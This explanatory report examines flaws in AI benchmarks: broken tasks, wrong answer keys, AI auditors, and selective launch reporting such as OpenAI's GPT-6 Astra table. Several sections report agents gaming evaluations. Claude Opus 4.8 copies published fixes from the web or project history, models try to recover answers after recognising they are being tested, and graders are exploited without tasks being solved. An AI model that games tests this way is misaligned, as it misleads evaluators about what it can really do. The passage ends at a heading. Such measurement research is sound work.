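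Two outsiders also audited the benchmark. One reviewed the whole set and reported on a web forum that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, because the description was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. OpenAI's estimate is much higher, but most of the difference seems to arise because OpenAI also counted tasks with weak tests, which make a task too easy. Without the tasks where weak tests were the main fault, OpenAI's totals fall to roughly 23% by the agents' count and 25% by the engineers'. These figures are approximate because many tasks had more than one fault.

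The other outsider used Claude to audit 100 random tasks and found that weak tests were the most common fault. Weak tests may have been less prominent in OpenAI's results because of how the tasks were sampled. A random sample includes many tasks that models pass, whereas OpenAI's filter drew partly on records of failures.

A top score of 80.3% is possible on a benchmark with 30% of its tasks broken, because models can pass broken tasks. Weak tests accept incomplete work, and a model can sometimes guess or remember the detail that a strict test requires.

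### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the grader compares that answer with the reference answer. This is much simpler than running a software project's tests, but few people can check whether the reference answer is right.

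Expert mathematicians reviewed each FrontierMath problem before Epoch AI accepted it. Epoch also ordered second reviews of a random subsample, which found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. Later, in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch reported knowing of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be conservative. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that an outside reader had earlier noticed that the first public example made no sense as stated, apparently before anyone else had reported it. The problem's author agreed, and Epoch corrected it.

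The type of fault in a problem determines how it can be corrected. The change notes in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describe two Tier 4 problems that Epoch corrected in January 2026. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch re-graded the saved answers and found that five models had solved it. The other had a faulty statement, so the models had answered the wrong question, and Epoch had to run the stronger models on it again.

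On May 11, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. On June 12, Epoch released version 2, which corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Together, these make up 42% of the benchmark, about eight times the rate in the early subsample.

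Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors as "small but critical". The newsletter *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall* mentions lost minus signs, off-by-one counts and correct solutions that their authors had copied wrongly into the checking code, though it gives no source. Such slips are easy to make and hard to find in a problem that takes days to solve.

Scores rose for all the models, but Epoch found that the rankings stayed similar. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that relies partly on a secondary leaderboard, gives GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score as about 35% before the corrections and 72.5% after. Anyone who had concluded from the old score that GPT-5.5 failed most research-level problems would have been wrong, while someone who only wanted to know which model was better would have lost little. (Digital Applied also writes that Epoch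 considers the 42% error rate comparable to that of other major benchmarks. Epoch made that comparison about its early estimate of 5%.)

The corrections may not explain all of GPT-5.5's jump. Its old score corresponds to 17 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. Version 2 corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If GPT-5.5 still solved those 17 and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would score 29 of 41, or 71%. The corrections can explain nearly the whole rise only if GPT-5.5 solved practically every corrected problem. Differences between runs or settings may also have contributed.

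Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.5 reportedly helped find many of the errors. If reviewers look for errors where a model disagrees with the answer key, they will tend to correct the problems that the model had already answered correctly.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems, owned them, and could see all the statements and most of the solutions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known the details.

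Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of version 1, and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the rest. In Tier 4, it scored 25% and 55%, respectively. Epoch did not consider either difference statistically significant. These results give no clear sign that OpenAI's access raised its scores, although the samples are small. Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, was the first model to lead on version 2, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

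### Wrong answers in MMLU

MMLU is useful for studying wrong answer keys, even though it isn't an agent benchmark, because it has no test suites or software environments that could add errors of their own. In a preprint of December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used models to search for errors in it. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Yue and Vance gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and looked for questions where all 12 chose the same answer but the key had a different one.

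There were 69 such questions. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review presented in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), had already covered 34 of them and found the key wrong in each. Yue and Vance found the key wrong in 29 of the remaining 35 and left the other six unresolved. The key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases.

One question is about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The answer key is that both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is standard economics because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

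The 63 wrong keys are only 1.2% of the questions, but Yue and Vance's method detects an error only when every model rejects the key. It misses the error if even one model makes the same mistake as the question's author or has memorised the official answer. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among these questions, and the method would have missed 51 of them. Adding those 51 to the 63 gives at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1%.

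### Auditing by AI agents

Epoch's review took a team of experts, and few benchmarks get that much attention. Wang and colleagues built Auto Benchmark Audit, which uses AI agents for the whole review. One agent collects a task's instructions, tests, reference answer and environment files. A second, running on Claude Opus 4.7, inspects them for faults and must cite the file that supports each finding. It rates a fault as major if the fault makes the task unsolvable, and minor if someone with enough expertise could work around it.

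A check of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%.

| Domain | Tasks | Major fault | Only minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medical | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Multimodal | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
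| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |

These rates count flags, some of which will be wrong. Wang and colleagues tested the auditor on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks whose maintainers had independently proposed fixes for 21 separate faults. The auditor found 14 of them exactly and three more in part. It also flagged tasks that the maintainers had left alone. The researchers checked 11 of those findings by hand and found that eight were right and one was partly right. The auditor flagged the Pylint and SymPy tasks too, without access to OpenAI's article about them.

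This is decent evidence that the system finds real faults, but it doesn't directly confirm the 25.7%. On Terminal-Bench 2, the auditor ran on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and could read records of agents attempting the tasks. In the large survey, it had only the task files.

The low rate for mathematics is also hard to reconcile with FrontierMath's 42%. The difference is probably due in part to the unusual difficulty of FrontierMath's problems. The audit may also have missed wrong answers, because an auditor can spot an ambiguous question by reading it but has to solve the problem to catch a lost minus sign in the answer.

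Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some models' rankings. So rankings on other benchmarks may be less stable than those on FrontierMath.

Tu and colleagues' system, BenchGuard, specialises in finding mismatches between the parts of a task. It gives a model the instructions, reference solution, grading code and environment settings together and has it check whether they agree. It found the ScienceAgentBench task with two different data files this way. In another task from the same benchmark, the instructions require drugs to be given in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading code searches for names such as "Foscarnet". A reviewer would have to read both to notice the mismatch.

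BenchGuard found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all 12, although annotators and nine subject experts had reviewed the tasks before release. Because BenchGuard supplied the list, the confirmation doesn't show how many faults it missed. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, is a better test of that because experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks, correcting 24 faults. Five models running BenchGuard together matched 20 of those faults exactly, for less than $15.

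Using five models finds more faults than using one, but it also produces more flags for people to check. Tu and colleagues warn that BenchGuard's confidence labels are not calibrated probabilities and that experts must judge each finding. With simpler detectors, most flags can be wrong. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a software search for repeated exam questions whose official answers differed between printings. The software flagged 27 groups, but a manual check found real conflicts in only two. Fourteen of the others depended on pictures that were missing from the text, and nine were false alarms caused by spacing or punctuation.

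### Do AI auditors favour the answers that AI models give?

Language models learn from similar text and can make the same mistakes. If an AI auditor gives the same wrong answer as the models on the leaderboard, it will mark a correct answer key as faulty, and changing the key will give those models credit for a wrong answer.

Agreement between AI answers doesn't prove them right. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical questions on which eight AI-generated answers all agreed. Between 13.4% and 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong on three standard benchmarks, and 79.0% were wrong on a much harder one. The rate depends on the model, and one specialised medical model was wrong in only 6.2% of its unanimous answers on one of the benchmarks. Some of the official answers behind these figures may be wrong too. Still, the contrast with Yue and Vance's 63 out of 63 is too large to assume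 that results on MMLU apply to specialist exams.

One possible safeguard is a second AI reviewer. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 medical questions. It answered each question itself before judging the answer key, and it did not see the tested models' answers. It flagged 136 questions, and a second AI reviewer, told to defend the key, upheld 125 of the flags. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but barely changed the ranking of the 12 models.

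A second model's agreement may add little, however. In *Unanimously Wrong*, telling a model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous votes. Giving the model retrieved evidence against the answer changed 14.0–26.5% of the wrong votes and 3.3–5.5% of the correct ones. *From Small to Large* leaves the final check of its flagged questions to clinicians.

Human review is the main reply to the objection, and the results are fairly reassuring. OpenAI's engineers, who formed their own view first, found more broken SWE-Bench Pro tasks than the agents did. If the agents had been inventing faults to excuse other models' failures, the engineers should have found fewer. The ScienceAgentBench team accepted all 12 faults in their own work. In two of Yue and Vance's 63 cases, the human reviewers rejected both the answer key and the answer the models shared, so they were not just deferring to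 the models, although EconoTimes does not report whether they knew which answer the models had chosen. Many faults in coding tasks can also be confirmed without expert opinion. For example, the Pylint tests import a function that the bug report doesn't name.

In this kind of human review, however, the reviewers see only what the AI flagged, so they can reject false alarms but will not find a wrong key that the models agree with. Auditors who start from disagreements will therefore mostly correct keys in the models' favour, and the corrected scores may be somewhat too high even if every correction is right. To measure this bias, experts would have to review a random sample that includes tasks the models passed. *From Small to Large* partly does this by adding 60 questions that all 12 models had answered correctly, but its auditor was also a model.

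## How much of a score can come from answers the agent found?

Even on a sound task with a correct answer key, a pass is weak evidence of ability if the agent came across the answer. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro are especially exposed to this problem because their tasks are bugs that developers have already fixed. The benchmark's authors set a copy of each project back to the moment before the fix, but the fix itself still exists and may be within the agent's reach in:

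- the model's training data, if it includes the project's later code (this is called contamination);
- the project's history, a record of changes that often comes with the copy and can extend past the fix;
- the public web, where anyone can read the project's current code.

A fix passes the tests whether the agent copied it or worked it out. To measure the effect of copying, evaluators can block access to the repository's history and the web, run the benchmark again and see how far the score falls. They can't remove benchmark answers from the training data of a finished model, so the evidence about this kind of contamination is less direct.

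### SWE-Bench Pro with and without access

The most detailed before-and-after comparison comes from Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor and trains its own coding model, Composer. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) describes an audit of 731 SWE-Bench Pro trajectories from Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning level. An AI agent read each task and the whole trajectory, without knowing whether the run had passed, and judged whether Claude had retrieved the known answer.

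In 57% of the trajectories, Opus 4.8 found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it took the fix from the project's history. It had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. Jain doesn't report how often the auditor was wrong, but this kind of retrieval is fairly easy to recognise because the trajectory shows the page the agent opened and the code it then wrote.

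Cursor then replaced each project's history with a single snapshot and blocked network access except to sites that distribute software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The 63% and the 14-point fall measure different things. If Opus 4.8 had needed the published fix for every task where it retrieved one, its score would have dropped to about 32%. The score dropped only to 73%, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without the fix.

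Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro, saw a similar pattern. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%). They also cite a separate repair of the benchmark in which closing the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Those 15 roughly indicate how many results change by chance, so chance can't explain most of the 186.

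An earlier audit by the company Datacurve is harder to reconcile with Cursor's results. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), Datacurve found that copying from the project's history accounted for about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's reviewed passes on SWE-Bench Pro and 25% of Claude Opus 4.6's. In Cursor's test, Opus 4.6 lost less than one point when access was closed. Perhaps Opus 4.6 could have solved nearly all of those tasks anyway, or the two set-ups produced different behaviour. Jain notes that retrieval attempts became more frequent when the model was instructed to keep working without stopping.

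### Did closing access remove legitimate help?

Some of the drop in score may come from losing legitimate help, because Cursor's restrictions also removed online documentation and the code's older history, which programmers read to learn why code looks the way it does. Jain therefore treats the gap as a proxy for the combined effect of the leaks, not as an exact count of passes that came from found answers.

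The differences between models suggest that ordinary help was a small part of it. Cursor applied the same restrictions on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark that covers several programming languages:

| Model and reasoning level | Open access | Restricted access | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
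| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

If documentation and old history were worth many points, Opus 4.6 should have lost more than 0.3. This isn't conclusive, because newer models may make better use of documentation, but it would be odd if Opus 4.8 depended on these sources so much more than Opus 4.6 did. Under the restrictions, Opus 4.6 also rose from last place among these five to second, and Composer 2.5 fell from second place to last.

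Retrieval also exaggerated the benefit of more reasoning. Raising the reasoning level from "high" to "max" increased Opus 4.8's score by 8.1 points with open access but only 2.8 points with restricted access.

Cursor has a commercial interest, since Jain's article recommends private benchmarks such as the company's own CursorBench. But Cursor's model, Composer, had the largest gap on SWE-Bench Pro, and Jain says the company doesn't treat Composer's ordinary score there as reliable.

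The restricted scores could still be too high. Package sites stayed open because agents need them to install software, and a newer version of a package may contain the fix. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US standards institute NIST, found agents getting fixes this way on SWE-bench Verified. Evaluators also differ in what they restrict. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a set-up that hides the history but blocks only GitHub's addresses, and warns that this may not be enough. Dan and colleagues let the agent connect only to the model.

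Under that strictest rule, Claude Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark. So a high score on such tasks doesn't require web access, though it could still come partly from memory, which blocking the network can't remove.

### Agents look for answers even when there are none

Blocking access stops an agent from finding the answer, but the agent may still look for it. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested models on 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, with network access blocked and all of the projects' later history removed. Nearly every model tried to recover the answer, some after recognising that they were being tested.

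The attempts were rare on easy tasks and concentrated on the hardest ones. The experiment didn't measure any effect on scores, but if the same pattern holds on leaky benchmarks, retrieval adds most to the score on the tasks meant to separate the best models from the rest. Gui argues that models learn the habit by training in environments that leak their answers, which is plausible, but Gui observed only finished models.

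### Fixes that models remember

OpenAI also looked for contamination in its February 2026 review of SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details they could have learned only from training. GPT-5 could see the reference solution, so a second model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

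All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number, and its answer included the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

Memory can also help a model pass an unfair test. One task's tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added such a setting around version 4.1. A stronger programmer who had never seen the project's later code could easily fail these tests.

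This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points they gained. OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks affected, and a model that can recite a fix might have solved the task without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI gave this as a reason to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where answers turned out to leak mainly through the repository history and the web.

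An older result suggests how large the effect could be. On two sets of short programming exercises, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (cited in Ganhotra's 2026 *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*) found a gap of 32–62.5% between models' performance on the exercises most similar to their training data and on those least similar. Common exercises may also be easier, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

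### What the 15% figure means

An agent that can search the web can find answers to question-and-answer benchmarks too. A NIST background page on cheating says that blocking Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, lowered performance by about 15%. The original result is much narrower than a 15% drop in the whole score.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. The agents found about 3.4% of the questions, with their answers, on Hugging Face. Those questions might have been easier than the rest, so the researchers retested the agents on them with the site blocked. Accuracy on these questions fell by about 15%. Even if this means 15 percentage points, the total score would fall by only about half a point.

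Half a point can matter when scores are close, but it is far less than Cursor's 14 points. The effect also varied between benchmarks. On GPQA, the agents found leaked copies of 2–4% of the questions but were no more accurate on those than on the rest. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never opened a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read the datasets there.

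Answers also leak from sites other than Hugging Face. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found the strongest leaks in older medical exams that websites and forums had copied widely, but it also found leaks in recently released question sets.

### Artificial Analysis drops SWE-Bench Pro

In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index, which combines several benchmarks, because some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, a benchmark made by Datacurve.

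Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points on the index, passing Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. Its rise is consistent with Cursor's finding that closing access lowered GPT models' scores less than Opus 4.8's. But the new benchmark has different tasks, so the 11-point rise doesn't measure how much other models had copied.

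Artificial Analysis has since started penalizing agents for looking up solutions instead of preventing them from doing so. Its index now includes FrontierCode 2.0, in which agents keep their internet access but score zero on a task if they look up the original project's solution. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, agents may install packages and read documentation. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* tells the AI judge to consider what the agent obtained, not where it connected. Agents can therefore still get legitimate help, but if the judge misses a looked-up solution, the agent keeps the credit for it.

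### Cheating or ordinary engineering?

Many programmers would object to calling this cheating. An engineer with a bug in a public software package should check whether someone has already fixed it. On this view, an agent that finds the fix in a minute has done good work, and a test that blocks web access measures an artificial way of working.

Hamin and Edelman define cheating by its effect on the measurement, and they don't dispute that the agent may have behaved reasonably. Under their definition, an agent cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it. NIST's background page adds that the evaluator's intent matters, not the model's. If the evaluator wanted to know whether an agent can repair an unsolved bug, a copied repair doesn't show that it can, even if nobody forbade copying. The UK's AI Security Institute puts more weight on rules.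 Its definition, quoted by CyberScoop, covers shortcuts that are outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly disallow.

Hamin and Edelman also distinguish finding the answer from gaming the grader, and the engineering defence is much weaker for gaming the grader. *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks* reports that Berkeley researchers obtained near-perfect scores on eight prominent agent benchmarks without solving a single task.

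Different definitions can produce very different counts. Gui counts searching for the answer as attempted cheating even when there is nothing to find, while Artificial Analysis passes an agent that searches, finds nothing and then solves the task itself. Gui also counts remembering a fix from training as honest work, although OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because models did this. Hamin and Edelman found that looking up newer code explained at least 0.1% of results in their SWE-bench Verified logs. That is far below Cursor's 63%, but Hamin and Edelman studied older models and a different benchmark, and their figure is a lower bound.

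An open-access score isn't a good guide to work on private code or new bugs, where no published fix exists, even though the engineering defence is right about the agent's conduct. Jain accepts that some tests should allow broad access if evaluators decide what they want to measure and explain the set-up.

An evaluator who considers retrieval legitimate should disclose that the agent had access to the repository's history and the web, and how many passes relied on a published fix. An evaluator who considers it cheating should state exactly what they blocked, how reviewers looked for retrieval, and how many passes were disallowed. NIST encourages evaluators to share their methods for reviewing trajectories along with the results.

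Companies' disclosures seldom go this far. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 marked its SWE-Bench Pro score with a note about "evidence of memorization", and that Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote. Readers can't tell from such notes how many points to take off. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to report its checks for leaks and to give a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. Cursor did something similar for access to solutions by giving two scores for Opus 4.8. The 87.1% score measures how well it fixes bugs whose solutions may be online, while the 73.0% score is the better guide for a company whose code has never been public.

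## What goes wrong when a company announces its results?

Several people usually handle a score before it appears in a launch announcement. At OpenAI, different research teams calculate the scores for different benchmarks and send them to a central team for publication. Someone also has to decide which run to report and which competitors' scores to put beside it, often shortly before the launch.

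A misleading number on a launch page may be an error, such as a mislabelled bar or a misconfigured test, or a correct result that the company chose because it looks better than the alternatives. Deception is a more serious charge, and it requires evidence that someone knew the number would mislead readers and published it for that reason. A launch page rarely contains such evidence, but earlier versions of the page can help. Web archives saved OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra while the company was still changing it.

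### The GPT-6 Astra launch

OpenAI planned to announce Astra at 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026. It published the page shortly after that, then took it down. OpenAI first told Fortune that the cause was a bug in its publishing system, then that it was an internet outage. It later said it couldn't disclose the reason, but that the reason had nothing to do with the scores.

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune article, compares archived copies of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The first copy dates from 2:23 p.m. By about 5:20 p.m., when the page was back online, scores on five benchmarks had changed. The last column of this table comes from a later copy of the page. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor.

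| Benchmark and model | First copy | Changed to | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination benchmark, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Internal hallucination benchmark, Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
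| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The FrontierMath change mattered most for the comparison with Anthropic. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Fable 5.1 briefly grew from 10 points to 20. The revision was probably a mistake, at least for Sol. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) had listed Sol at 82.93% in July, which matches OpenAI's first and last figures but not the 80.5% in between.

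Some revisions made Astra look less impressive. Both Anthropic models' scores rose on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians. ExploitBench measures whether an agent can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On the version with recent flaws, Astra's score of 39.0% was seven times Sol's original score but only a little over three times Sol's revised score.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its "best estimate of available model performance". It added that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the saved version of the model, the scaffold and the run. That could account for the small changes on Terminal-Bench and HealthBench, but not for Fable 5.1's ten-point fall, which is about four problems on a test of 41. Chance probably doesn't explain the changes in hallucination rates either, because both models'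 rates fell together and later returned to exactly their old values. A change in the test or the calculation would explain them better, but OpenAI did not identify one.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning an evaluation under different conditions to get a higher score. They pointed out that this is quick and helps with marketing. The 0.2-point gain on Terminal-Bench fits their suspicion, since OpenAI replaced a number that was already good enough. The restored scores fit it less well, because a company seeking the best numbers would presumably have kept the 2% hallucination rate. The archived copies can't settle the question because they show when a number changed, not whether anyone ran a new test.

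Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the updates. He told Forlini that the model version, its settings, the scaffold and the grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. This is a good defence of late changes to Astra's own scores, but a weaker one for changes to the other six rows of the table, which cover models that were already on sale.

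### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The most widely repeated number from the launch was Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize ran the test itself and got this score with a scaffold called the Provider Adapter. Astra's best score with the Standard scaffold was 62.7%.

A game takes many requests to the model, and the scaffolds differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. With the Standard scaffold, the model writes notes and chooses which ones to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning (the text it produces before it answers) in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and it summarises long conversations.

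This matters because, as OpenAI had explained in July, the benchmark's official scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves.

ARC Prize published Astra's score and the cost of the run at every reasoning level (costs rounded to the nearest $100):

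| Reasoning level | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

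The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $18,800 compared with $26,100. Across the games that both scaffolds solved at the same reasoning level, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total.

Neither score is wrong. ARC Prize uses the Standard scaffold to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and it thinks a truly general AI should be able to manage its own notes. OpenAI argues that the other scaffold is closer to what customers get because it works the way ChatGPT and Codex do. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

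The problem is comparing scores across the two scaffolds. OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, but TNW points out that Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that Astra ran with two changed settings "to better match real-world performance", but doesn't mention there that Sol ran without them.

Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had found that these settings raised Sol's score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. A fairer comparison is therefore 62.7% with 7.8%, a gap of 55 points. Comparing 99.9% with 38.3% gives a gap of about 62 points, though those two scores come from different sets of games. Astra's improvement is real and very large, but the 92-point gap in the launch table overstates it by half to two-thirds.

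This is favourable selection, and OpenAI knew enough to avoid it. The evidence for deception is weak because OpenAI disclosed Astra's scaffold and ARC Prize published both results on launch day.

The same row lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the testing window was too short to try more than one reasoning level on this benchmark, so ARC Prize used "high" and not "max". TNW also reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a scaffold built by Nvidia. Much of the 70-point gap between Astra and Opus 5 may therefore come from the scaffold. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, but comparing those scores still requires knowing which scaffold produced each one.

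### Other rows that mix test conditions

The ExploitGym row in OpenAI's table, like the ARC-AGI-3 row, combines different tests. ExploitGym is another test of software attacks, and OpenAI removed its six-hour time limit for Astra and Sol. The scores in the Claude Fable columns come from Claude Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. Astra has the highest score at 42.4%, against 30.4% for the Mythos model listed under Fable 5.1. OpenAI writes that its models work fast enough for the time limit to have little impact. Using Mythos probably helped Anthropic's score, since Fable's safeguards might have blocked the task. The row may well be a fair measure of ability, but it doesn't show how the Fable that most customers use would perform.

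OpenAI also treated Anthropic's test changes differently across benchmarks. For BenchCAD, it reported Claude scores that include three modifications from Anthropic's documentation. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it used the official settings and left out Anthropic's modified tasks and grading. OpenAI may have had good reasons for both decisions, but it doesn't give them in the footnotes.

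For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and had GPT-5.4 grade the answers, following the benchmark's intended procedure. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, Opus 5 answered instead, so the score reported for Fable 5.1 partly reflects Opus 5's answers. Evaluators of Fable 5 had faced the same problem in June.

All of this information is on the launch page, which makes it less likely that the company meant to mislead. But most of it is in small print below the tables, where it is easy to miss.

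### The best result at any effort setting

According to another line of small print, OpenAI's scores are "the maximum at any effort". This means OpenAI can run a model at several reasoning levels on each benchmark and publish the highest result.

This rule probably explains a change before the launch. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result for the Provider Adapter at the "max" reasoning level. The published 99.9% is the result at "high", a lower level that happened to score better. Forlini saw 99.99% on the live page on September 4, but the later copy matches ARC Prize's figure.

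Choosing the highest of several results raises a score even when the settings are equally good, because it selects the luckiest run. The effect is small for the Provider Adapter, whose six scores average 98.3%, 1.6 points below the published score. The choice of setting matters much more with the Standard scaffold, where a customer who used "low" to save time would get 17.5%, not 62.7%.

The rule also means that scores in the same column may come from different settings. OpenAI reports on its page that Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. That figure comes from the "max" run, while the 99.9% comes from the "high" run. A company could avoid the problem by publishing one column per reasoning setting, with costs, as ARC Prize did.

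A company can also be selective in the text around a table. OpenAI calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". In OpenAI's own table, Astra leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE, but it trails Claude Fable 5 by 0.4 points on one version of FrontierCode and by 0.2 on the other. It also trails Claude Opus 5 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, by 67.0 to 68.1. TNW reports that Fable 5.1 leads that index with 70. The table omits that score, though OpenAI may not have had it in time. OpenAI did print the results in which Astra loses, so a careful reader can correct the claim from the same page.

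### Scores for models that customers cannot use

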